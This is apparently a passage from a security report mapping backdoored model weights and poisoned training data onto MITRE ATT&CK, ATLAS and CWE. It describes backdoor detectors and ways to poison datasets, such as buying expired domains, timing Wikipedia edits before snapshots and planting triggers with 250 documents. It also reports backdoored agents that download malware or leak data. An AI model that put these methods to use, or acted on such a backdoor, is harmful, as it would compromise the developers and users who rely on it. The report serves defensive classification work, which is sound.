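| Microsoft's scanner | Models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 backdoored models found and no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* |
| Hughes and colleagues' token ranking | Six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases |
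| Khilar's weight analysis | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | Part of the trigger found in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapter detector | Adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters | 100 per cent accuracy |
| Tanveer's scanner | 22 models, 5 of them backdoored | 4 labelled "backdoored"; the fifth and all 17 clean models labelled "suspicious" |

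These percentages aren't comparable, because the researchers used different models and planted different backdoors. Microsoft's scanner has the best evidence of working on a model whose trigger and harmful behaviour are both unknown. Tanveer's scanner may help an analyst decide what to examine first, but it did not clear any clean models.

### Exposed registries and the lack of confirmed attacks

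Companies often store models inside container images kept in Docker registries. Anyone who can write to a company's registry could replace a model there, and the company's systems might install the altered version automatically.

*Silent Sabotage*, a report published under Trend Micro's TrendAI name, found 8,817 private registries on the internet that required no login. About 71 per cent (6,259) appeared to let anyone upload images. The researchers judged this from the servers' responses and did not upload anything. An independent researcher who uploaded harmless images succeeded with 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, which makes Trend Micro's estimate plausible.

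Trend Micro analysed 3,579 registries in detail and found 1,453 different AI models that outsiders could download. Almost half were in ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. ONNX has no built-in check that a file is authentic, so an attacker could edit the weights and upload the image again under the same name. Some of these models may have been in registries that did not accept uploads.

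The study, which is the source of ATLAS case AML.CS0028, demonstrated exposure rather than a known attack. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record, *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, the researchers carried out the tampering in a mock-up, and the case is classified as an "exercise". Trend Micro, however, announced the case as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack", and Verma and Patel, writing for the same company, list it as an incident in which backdoored models reached users. Neither the study nor the record supports those descriptions.

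As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using backdoored weights against real users. The malicious models that JFrog and ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face ran ordinary code and had no learned backdoor. ATLAS rates publishing poisoned models as "realized", according to PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Models*, but the description does not specify whether the poison is in the weights or in code.

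*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also flagged a released model that censored certain topics. This censorship is hidden conditional behaviour, but it is not evidence that an outside attacker planted it. The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that they are rare, because victims would struggle to notice them.

### Are weights application software?

T1195.002 covers the manipulation of "application software" before the final consumer receives it. Suppose an attacker replaces the model in a vendor's finished chatbot with a backdoored one before delivery. MITRE's text includes replacing compiled releases, and weights resemble compiled code because they determine what the product does but people can't easily read them. Microsoft describes a language model as weights together with the code that runs them, which supports treating the two as one product.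 Verma and Patel argue that companies should treat models as software, but they are giving security advice, not interpreting ATT&CK.

On the other hand, weights do nothing until a program reads them, much like the contents of a database. MITRE's known examples of T1195.002 involve malicious programs or installers. Under its detection guidance, defenders look for an update that writes program files, starts unexpected processes and contacts unfamiliar servers. A chatbot with backdoored weights could give harmful answers for months without doing any of this.

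The argument for T1195.002 is stronger when the weights are distributed as part of an application. Changing the weights then changes the application, and the definition does not require the changed component to be executable. The detection guidance describes typical cases and does not limit the definition.

If a developer downloads the weights separately and builds them into an application, T1195.001 is the closer match, as it is for other downloaded models. However, that entry does not mention weights.

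### Does changed behaviour count as Initial Access?

T1195's tactic, Initial Access, is a bigger obstacle to applying it to weights than the word "software" is. If a backdoored classifier approves a fraudulent loan, the attacker gets money from the bank but doesn't gain access to its computers. T1195.002 also describes attackers who "move on to additional tactics" against selected victims, which implies that the compromised product gives them a foothold.

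MITRE takes a broader view in ATLAS. Its definition of AML.T0010, *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, allows initial access through "the Model itself", but adds that the attacker sometimes needs secondary access to complete the attack. The record for AML.CS0028 puts the change to the weights under Persistence, the upload of the altered image under Initial Access and the resulting misclassification under Impact, so even in ATLAS the misclassification in this case does not count as access.

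The objection is weaker for agents. BadAgent's trigger caused an agent to download a Trojan, which gave the attacker the same kind of foothold as a malicious package. The data-stealing backdoor is a less clear case. Sending data out is not a foothold, but the attacker's server also returned text that prompted the agent to collect more data, which gave the attacker some control over the agent.

| What the backdoored model does | Does the attacker get a foothold? | Best ATT&CK label |
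|---|---|---|
| A classifier gives wrong answers | No | No exact T1195 entry |
| A coding model writes vulnerable code | Not until someone deploys the code and the attacker exploits it | No exact T1195 entry for the model; T1190 if the attacker exploits the code in a public-facing application |
| An agent in a finished product downloads malware | Yes | T1195.002 |
| An agent downloads malware because a developer added a backdoored model | Yes | T1195.001 |

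AML.T0010 describes the first two cases better than T1195 does. An analyst who must give them a T1195 number should use the parent entry, because its wording covers "products" in general, and note that the attacker did not gain access to the network.

### Testing three CWE entries

CWE-506, Embedded Malicious Code, is hard to apply to a backdoored model because a learned backdoor contains no identifiable code. Microsoft makes the same distinction, describing a poisoned model as one that has learned a conditional instruction rather than one that executes malicious code. An analyst could argue that weights are instructions in numerical form, but then any unwanted behaviour deliberately trained into a model would count as malicious code. CWE-506 fits EvilModel (2021) much better, because it stored actual malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, with little effect on the model's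 performance.

CWE-1357, Reliance on Insufficiently Trustworthy Component, applies to the product that uses the model. It fits when a company installs an adapter from an unknown publisher for work where a hidden fault could cause serious harm. The weakness exists whether or not the adapter has a backdoor, so the company could correct it in advance. Few users can verify how a downloaded model was trained, so if unverified training alone were enough, CWE-1357 would apply to nearly every product built on a downloaded model. The label is more useful when the company ignored a specific warning or had a more trustworthy model available.

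CWE-1039 covers products that use automated recognition, such as image classifiers, and fail to handle inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong result. BadNets fits this wording because a yellow square changes how the classifier recognizes a stop sign. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that a backdoored input can count as an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a model. However, CWE-1039 describes the failure, not its cause, and an honestly trained classifier can have the same weakness. It doesn't fit a language model that writes insecure code, because that model isn't categorizing its input. It also doesn't fit a backdoor triggered by an ordinary topic, because nobody has altered the input.

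The exposed registries are easier to classify. CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function, applies to a registry that accepts uploads without a login. CWE-494 applies to a build system that then downloads and runs the replaced image without checking its integrity. Both labels describe how the altered model reached the company, and both would also apply if the attacker had hidden ordinary malware in the image instead.

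## How does poisoned training data reach a model, and does T1195 cover it?

Unlike a dishonest supplier, an outsider has to get poisoned examples into a dataset that someone else assembles. Some poisoned data has no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to repeat a false claim whenever its subject comes up.

### Where outsiders can add data

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, language models learn mostly from text that automated crawlers collect from the web. Anyone who can publish or edit a web page may contribute to that text, though they can't be sure a crawler will find the page or a developer will keep it. Developers also download public datasets, many of which draw on the same web pages.

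Fine-tuning needs far less data, and people write or label much of it. According to the ATLAS entry for compromised data (AML.T0010.002), which MITRE D3FEND's *Data* reproduces, companies often hire outside services to label private datasets, and an attacker can change the labels these services produce.

Some training data comes from other models. A developer may use a large model to generate thousands of answers and then train a smaller model to imitate them. If the large model has an unwanted trait, the smaller one may acquire it.

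### Web addresses that change owners

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presents two ways an attacker could do this with little money or skill.

The first method exploits the way large image datasets are distributed. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. The list stays the same, but whoever owns a site can change the image behind an address. If the owner lets the domain name expire, anyone can buy it and choose the images that later users download. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

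| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it for under $1,000.

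To find out what this would achieve, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. They left the captions alone, since an attacker who buys a domain can't change them. In 60 per cent of attempts, the model misclassified a chosen picture as the researchers intended. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as obscene, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

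The researchers also bought expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. This may be an underestimate because they counted only downloads from a single internet address. Some large datasets also supply smaller ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, so poisoned images could reach people who never downloaded the larger dataset.

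Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used this method and found none. In one dataset, a single domain had both a new owner and different images, but the owner was only showing advertisements.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

The second method targets Wikipedia, which doesn't allow crawlers on its live site, so developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. English Wikipedia produced these twice a month at the time of the study. Volunteers reversed about half of all bad edits within five minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when the copying program reached it.

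The program copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made shortly before then could remain in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

The researchers used 18 months of editing records, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that 6.5 per cent of well-timed edits to English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot. The estimate is cautious about timing, but it doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its power to ban accounts. Wikipedias in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias tend to have more predictable snapshots, and datasets in languages other than English often depend more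 heavily on Wikipedia.

The effect on a model also depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia made up about 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a large public text dataset, so edits affecting 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would affect roughly 0.1 per cent of the Pile. More than 75 per cent of the training words for BERT, an earlier language model, came from Wikipedia, so the same edits would affect about 5 per cent of its training data.

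### What dataset maintainers changed

The researchers asked the maintainers of the image datasets to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image, so that users could discard any image that had changed. Six datasets now publish hashes, including LAION-400M and Conceptual 12M. The researchers also added hash checking as an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. Three datasets published after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

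Hashes work only if the download tool checks them. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each and found that only one per dataset verified them.

Checking hashes also removes many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for ordinary reasons, such as resizing or compression. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes the check.

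Hashes don't prevent frontrunning, because Wikipedia publishes the snapshot with the malicious edit already in it. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day while trusted moderators correct it. They estimated that random copying over 24 hours would protect 89.5 per cent of articles, provided the attacker didn't keep restoring the edit. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper doesn't report a change to the snapshots.

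### How 250 documents affected models of four sizes

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage mattered. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main experiment, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's training data had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's.

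The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

The researchers judged success by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is and rises sharply for gibberish. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly deteriorated. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for all four model sizes.

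#### From documents to percentages

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which read 260 billion tokens, the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training data. The last column of this table shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach that share.

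| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

In these experiments, adding clean data didn't protect a model, because the same 250 documents worked whether the model trained on 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. Clean data would have made the attacker's task larger if success depended on the percentage of poisoned documents. Few attackers could get 155,000 documents into a training set, but one person could write and publish 250.

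Souly and colleagues found only that attacks didn't become harder as models grew. They conclude that attacks become easier, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert documents. It may, but nobody in the study had to get a document past a crawler or a filter.

Getting 250 documents into a dataset could still take considerable effort. At Carlini and colleagues' success rate of 6.5 per cent, an attacker would need about 3,800 timed edits to get 250 into one Wikipedia snapshot, and editors would probably notice. Publishing the documents on the attacker's own websites would be easier, but a crawler might not collect them.

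#### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

The team also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, which ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The model did not switch languages after phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

When many poisoned examples appeared in the same training batch, the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model has to update its weights on poisoned data a certain number of times, so each example has more effect when they are spread across batches, as would happen naturally with documents scattered across the web.

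Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The same pattern held when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. An attacker could reach this stage by infiltrating the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though they note that researchers know less about how practical that would be.

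### How far the finding extends

The figure of 250 examples applies to one simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Anthropic describes the planted behaviours as "low-stakes", and producing gibberish is probably easier to learn than stealing data under particular circumstances. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviours need more examples.

The largest model was also small by commercial standards. In a hypothetical dataset of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 0.000004 per cent of the data, or roughly a fortieth of the smallest share in the experiment. The finding may hold at that scale, but the study didn't test it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

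Commercial models also go through further training before release. When Souly and colleagues continued training the Pythia model on only clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Zhang and colleagues had found that gibberish backdoors survived such training, but only tested models of at most 7 billion parameters, the largest of which were trained on less data than is usual for their size.

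Other researchers have studied poison without a trigger. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* found that replacing 0.001 per cent of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made the model more likely to repeat medical errors. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the medical misinformation had to affect answers to ordinary questions, on which the model had also read much accurate text.

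Vectra AI, which sells security products, also cites malware found in a trending Hugging Face repository in May 2026 as evidence that data poisoning is "no longer theoretical". The date and ranking suggest that this was the fake Privacy Filter. If so, it is a poor example of data poisoning, because victims ran a malicious script and no training data was involved.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) casts further doubt on clean data as a defence. It reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can even strengthen the poison's effect, and that this can happen without an attacker. The experiments used small open-weight models and mostly harmless traits, such as answering in another language or adopting a 19th-century persona. This doesn't contradict the weakening that Souly and colleagues saw, because they trained on clean data after the poison had taken effect instead of mixing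 the two.

### What filters catch

Developers usually filter web text before training to remove duplicates, spam, pages in unwanted languages and text that a classifier rates as poor. Such filters would probably catch many of Souly and colleagues' documents, since each contained a long run of random tokens. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have passed the filters.

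An attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, so a developer can estimate how much a filter helps. If 250 documents must get past a filter that catches 90 per cent, the attacker has to place 2,500 in the collection. At 99 per cent, the number rises to 25,000. Mistakenly discarding one clean document in a thousand would hardly affect pretraining, although it could matter for a small medical or legal dataset.

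This estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt. A gibberish filter won't stop a well-written article containing false medical advice. An attacker can also use a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned examples look harmless and have correct labels. The attacker hides the trigger in an ordinary feature of the example, so a reviewer who checks each label would find nothing wrong.

Statistical checks have a similar problem. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which training cuts off extreme values above a threshold τ. Suppose the correct label for an example is c. The attacker gives it the label

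c + ητ,

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the error. The poisoned label stays within the threshold as long as τ is at least c / (1 − η). For instance, if c is 1, τ is 10 and η is 0.5, the poisoned label is 6. That is far from the correct answer, but the check leaves it alone because it is below 10.

Filters can also fail because the poisoned data doesn't contain the behaviour it teaches. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who optimized training text so that a model learned a particular response to a secret prompt, even though the text contained neither the prompt nor the response. Even a developer who knew the prompt would not find it by searching the training data.

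Another approach, suggested by Carlini and colleagues, is to accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would force an attacker to control many sites, but it would also remove accurate material that appears only once.

### Traits passed on by another model

Data generated by another model can carry a trait that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model also came to prefer owls, even though the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

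The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models. This suggests that the numbers don't encode the preference in a way that every model could learn. A model's preferences slightly change which numbers it writes. If the second model starts from the same weights, training it to imitate those numbers moves its weights in the same direction as the first model's, so it acquires the preference too.

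Filtering out references to owls can't prevent this, and neither can reading every line. The developer would have to know which model produced the data and whether that model had unwanted traits. Using a generator with a different base model reduces the risk but doesn't remove ordinary poison, such as false statements in the generator's answers.

### Datasets that run code

Some datasets can compromise the machine that downloads them before any training starts. The ATLAS entry for compromised data covers traditional malware in datasets as well as poisoned examples.

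Hugging Face's datasets library used to support loading scripts, which were Python files that publishers included to download and arrange the data. These scripts ran with the user's access, much like the custom code in a model repository. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, dropped support for them, but older versions of the library can still run them.

A dataset without a script can also be unsafe:

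- Researchers sometimes save processed data in pickle files, which are as unsafe for data as they are for weights. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical data, can store pickled objects inside its own files too, but since 2019 it has refused to load them unless the user allows it.
- A compressed archive can exploit path traversal (CWE-22), as in the package registry example, so that unpacking it overwrites a program or a startup file.
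- A malformed image can exploit a bug in the program that opens it. In 2023, attackers exploited such a bug, CVE-2023-4863, in libwebp, a library that many programs use to display WebP images.

The image risk also applies to split-view poisoning. Someone who buys an expired domain can choose every byte that dataset users download from it, so they could send a malformed file instead of a poisoned picture. A hash check would stop either one if the maintainer had recorded the original image's hash.

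### Choosing between T1195 and T1565.001

None of T1195's sub-techniques mentions training data. T1195.001 comes closest, because a training set is a dependency in the informal sense that the developer can't build the model without it. But MITRE uses "dependency" for software that an application needs to function, and a finished model doesn't need its training data to run.

The parent technique's broader wording fits better. A published dataset is a product that people download and use, and the web addresses in an image dataset are part of how it reaches them. But MITRE's list of stages where compromise can occur does not mention data, and a model's wrong answers are not a form of Initial Access, as was also true with backdoored weights.

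ATT&CK's Stored Data Manipulation technique (T1565.001) may also cover poisoned training data. MITRE D3FEND's *Stored Data Manipulation* defines it as inserting, deleting or changing "data at rest" to influence outcomes or hide activity. The definition mentions effects on business processes and decision-making, which fits a poisoned model well. Glexia, a security company that publishes notes on ATT&CK, places the technique under the tactic Impact, which covers harm to a victim's systems and data. T1565.001 therefore doesn't require the changed data to provide a way into the network.

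The choice depends on where the data was when the attacker changed it. The ATLAS entry for poisoning, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data*, makes a similar distinction between poison that arrives through the supply chain and poison added by an attacker who already has access to the victim's system. T1565.001 suits the second case. Using it for the first would wrongly suggest that the attacker had reached the victim's own storage.

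| Case | ATT&CK label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker buys an expired domain and changes images in a listed dataset | T1195, parent only | The attacker alters a product's delivery before users receive it |
| An attacker edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot | T1195, parent only | The published snapshot is the altered product |
| Someone at an outside labelling service changes the labels | T1195, parent only | The customer receives an altered dataset |
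| An attacker publishes poisoned pages on a new website and a crawler collects them | No close match | Nobody has altered an existing product or its delivery |
| An intruder changes training files on the developer's server | T1565.001 | The victim already holds the data |
| A dataset runs malware when a developer loads it | T1195.001 | The loading code acts as a dependency |

The new website is the hardest case to classify. Attackers publish a poisoned page from scratch, as they do a typosquatted package, so an analyst could argue for treating the two alike. But a developer chooses to install the package, believing it to be a particular product. The page is one of billions that a crawler collects, and the developer may have no belief about what it is.

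As with backdoored weights, an analyst who uses the parent entry should note that the attacker gained no foothold. MITRE also added AI-focused techniques elsewhere in ATT&CK in release 20, so the current list is worth checking for a closer match. SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on space systems, lists poisoned training data separately as EX-0012.13, according to MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*.

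### Testing three CWE entries

For poisoned data, the product to examine is the one that accepts it, such as a download tool or a training pipeline.

#### CWE-345 and authentic data

CWE-345, Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity, covers products that accept invalid data because they don't adequately check where it came from or whether it is genuine. It fits split-view poisoning well because the download tool accepts whatever an image's address now returns, even if that is no longer the image the maintainer recorded. CWE-345 is a class, so an analyst should look for a narrower entry first. CWE-354, which covers failure to validate a checksum properly, is a closer fit for the FaceScrub scripts that ignored the hashes supplied with the dataset.

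CWE-345 doesn't fit a developer who trains on a frontrun Wikipedia snapshot. The snapshot came from Wikipedia and nobody changed it afterwards, so it would correctly pass a hash or signature check. Authentic data comes unaltered from its stated source, but it can still be false or harmful. Labels from a dishonest annotator are authentic in this sense, as are the number sequences written by a model that prefers owls. Complete provenance records would correctly identify the source in each case.

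#### CWE-349 and mixed sources

CWE-349, Acceptance of Extraneous Untrusted Data With Trusted Data, covers products that accept untrusted data along with trusted data and treat both as trusted. A typical example is a program that asks a server for one record and also stores extra records that the server had no authority to provide.

CWE-349 describes the Wikipedia snapshot better than CWE-345 does. Volunteers have done some review of most of the articles, but the snapshot also includes edits made minutes earlier, and the training pipeline treats them the same. Holding the snapshot for a day would reduce the weakness by giving moderators time to review recent edits. CWE-349 also fits a company that adds unchecked customer conversations to a carefully checked fine-tuning set.

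CWE-349 fits a general web crawl poorly, because the crawl has no trusted portion for the poisoned pages to accompany. Treating the whole crawl as trusted may be a mistake, but CWE-349 describes a different one. The entry also doesn't fit the annotator, because the company asked for the labels and decided to trust them.

#### CWE-494 and the limits of "code"

CWE-494, Download of Code Without Integrity Check, covers only code, so it doesn't fit split-view poisoning, even though a hash would fix that problem too. Captions and pictures are still data when a model learns from them, and reading the entry broadly enough to include them would make it apply to almost any data that affects a program's behaviour.

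CWE-494 applies when a tool downloads a dataset's loading script and runs it without checking it. If the dataset is a pickle file, CWE-502 describes the unsafe loading more directly. A single dataset may therefore need more than one label, such as CWE-494 for its loading script and CWE-345 for the images the script fetches.

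## Where do published mappings agree, conflict or leave gaps?

CWE's list for AI products, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (view 1448), leaves out most of the weaknesses that let compromised packages, models and datasets into a product. MITRE released the list with CWE 4.20 on 30 April 2026. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses CWE had at that time.

### What view 1448 contains

MITRE wrote no new weaknesses for the view. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 4.20 only grouped existing ones. Four of the 17 are specific to AI:

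| Entry | What the product does wrong |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Fails to handle inputs that someone has altered to make it recognize the wrong thing |
| CWE-1426 | Doesn't check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy |
| CWE-1427 | Builds prompts in such a way that the model can't tell outside text from the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434 | Runs a generative model with settings that produce too many errors or unexpected outputs |

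The other 13 are general software weaknesses that often appear in AI products. They include unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), path traversal (CWE-22), unprotected template engines (CWE-1336) and several kinds of code and command injection. MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250, which supports using that entry for an agent with more permissions than its task needs. Singh and colleagues chose CWE-862 and CWE-306 for agents with too much freedom. The view also includes CWE-862 but not CWE-306.

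Most of the 17 weaknesses in the view concern how a product handles its inputs and outputs. None covers a failure to check where a downloaded component came from or whether someone has altered it. This table shows whether the view includes the main weaknesses behind each kind of supply-chain attack.

| Kind of attack | In the view | Not in the view |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages and build tools | None | CWE-427, 494, 506, 522, 829, 1104 |
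| Malicious instruction files for agents | CWE-250, 1427 | CWE-494, 829 |
| Code that runs when a model loads | CWE-94, 502, 1336 | CWE-506, 829 |
| Backdoored weights | CWE-1039 | CWE-1357 |
| Poisoned or malicious datasets | CWE-22, 502 | CWE-345, 349, 354, 494 |

The view is most useful for model loading, because it includes CWE-502, the weakness that Semgrep found most often in Siddiq and colleagues' sample. It is least useful for packages, even though both LiteLLM attacks reached their victims through them.

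Analysts can still use entries outside the view, since a view is only a search aid. The omissions matter more when people use the view as a checklist. MITRE also offers it to customers as a way to ask developers to meet minimum expectations for secure code. A customer who copied the 17 entries into a contract would require the supplier to load pickle files safely, but not to verify the packages and models it downloads.

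CWE-1426 is the view's closest match for many backdoored language models. Suppose an agent runs every command its model writes, and a backdoor makes the model write a command that downloads malware. The agent's failure to check the command is a flaw that its developers could have corrected without knowing about the backdoor. But the agent would have the same flaw with a clean model, so CWE-1426 doesn't record that anyone tampered with the weights. Output checks also catch only behaviour that a policy describes, so a coding model that occasionally writes subtly vulnerable code might pass.

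### Why poisoned data has no entry of its own

In its note on the view, MITRE says it is "still difficult to distinguish common AI/ML related attacks from the underlying weaknesses". MITRE adds that much of the recent research has focused on attacks or on how AI systems are built.

Data poisoning illustrates the difficulty, because the term describes what an attacker does. A CWE entry would have to describe the condition in a product that allows the attack, perhaps "trains on outside data without limiting the influence of unreviewed material". It is unclear how a developer could avoid this weakness in pretraining, where Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor. An entry that applied to nearly every training pipeline would not help engineers improve their own.

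A narrower entry might work better. For example, buying labels from a contractor without ever checking a sample is a specific fault that a company can correct. An entry for that fault would distinguish companies that check their labels from those that don't.

MITRE's note allows for CWE entries about trained behaviour, because it says CWE defines most weaknesses by a product's potentially insecure behaviour, whether that comes from design, code, configuration or data. A backdoor in a model's weights could therefore count as a weakness even though weights are not code. But the note also says that many reported AI vulnerabilities result from common weaknesses in the surrounding software.

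In a related argument, NVIDIA says that an individual model is usually the wrong thing to give a CVE identifier, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load models. It lists poisoned training data among the problems that look like vulnerabilities but don't meet the CVE definition. The argument is convincing for malicious pickle files, since a safer loader protects users from all of them. It is less convincing for backdoored weights, because repairing the framework wouldn't remove the backdoor and users would still need some public record of which model to avoid.

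*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate list, an "AI-CWE", and a vulnerability database that would cover problems such as biased training data and flawed algorithms. These would give AI-specific problems a clear place. But one model repository can contain both a backdoor and an ordinary pickle exploit, and an analyst would have to look them up in different lists.

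### What changed in CWE 5.0

CWE 5.0 adds 16 weaknesses, including CWE-1461, which concerns differences between a simulated hardware design and the finished implementation. MITRE's comparison of versions 4.20 and 5.0 shows no change in the relationships of the AI-specific group, so that group still has four members. This is indirect evidence that none of the new weaknesses is about backdoored weights or poisoned data. MITRE changed the relationships of the general group, so that group's membership may differ from the April list.

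MITRE also revised the descriptions of several entries that apply to supply-chain attacks, including CWE-494, CWE-506, CWE-1039 and CWE-1357. The revisions may not change which cases the entries cover, because version 5.0 adds a field for technical details that help readers distinguish similar weaknesses. Still, a mapping should state which version the analyst used.

MITRE can also now record the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises, and the phases in which a team can detect or reduce it. This could make weaknesses in training easier to describe. Earlier versions of CWE followed the phases of conventional software development, which don't always suit AI. CWE already has an AI Working Group to find and fix gaps in its coverage, according to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*.

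### How ATLAS divides the AI supply chain

Unlike CWE and T1195, ATLAS has separate entries for models and data. MITRE divides AML.T0010, AI Supply Chain Compromise, into six sub-techniques, including the five in this table. The definition of AML.T0010 does not mention T1195, so the last column is based on a comparison of what the entries cover.

| ATLAS sub-technique | What the attacker compromises | Closest ATT&CK entry |
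|---|---|---|
| AML.T0010.000, Hardware | Chips and devices that run AI models | T1195.003 |
| AML.T0010.001, AI Software | Libraries and other parts of the AI software stack | T1195.001, or T1195.002 for a finished application |
| AML.T0010.002, Data | Datasets and their labels | T1195, or T1195.001 if the dataset runs code |
| AML.T0010.003, Model | The model itself | T1195.001 or T1195.002 if the attacker gains a foothold, otherwise T1195 |
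| AML.T0010.004, Container Registry | An image stored under an existing name or tag | Depends on who owns the registry |

The hardware entries correspond most closely. MITRE's *Hardware* names the processors that AI systems often use, such as GPUs and TPUs, while T1195.003 refers to hardware in general.

MITRE's *Container Registry* entry (AML.T0010.004) is harder to match to T1195 because it covers two situations. In both, an attacker replaces an image in a victim's registry with a manipulated one, which people or automated pipelines then download. If the registry belongs to a supplier, the supplier's customers receive an altered product, and T1195 applies to them. If the registry holds a company's own images, the attacker has changed something the company already had, which T1195 does not cover.

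The sub-techniques also overlap because four of those in the table are defined by component and the container entry is defined by delivery channel. MITRE notes that a container image may include a manipulated model, so an analyst could record both AML.T0010.003 and AML.T0010.004. Trend Micro's study of exposed registries, which became AML.CS0028, describes this combination.

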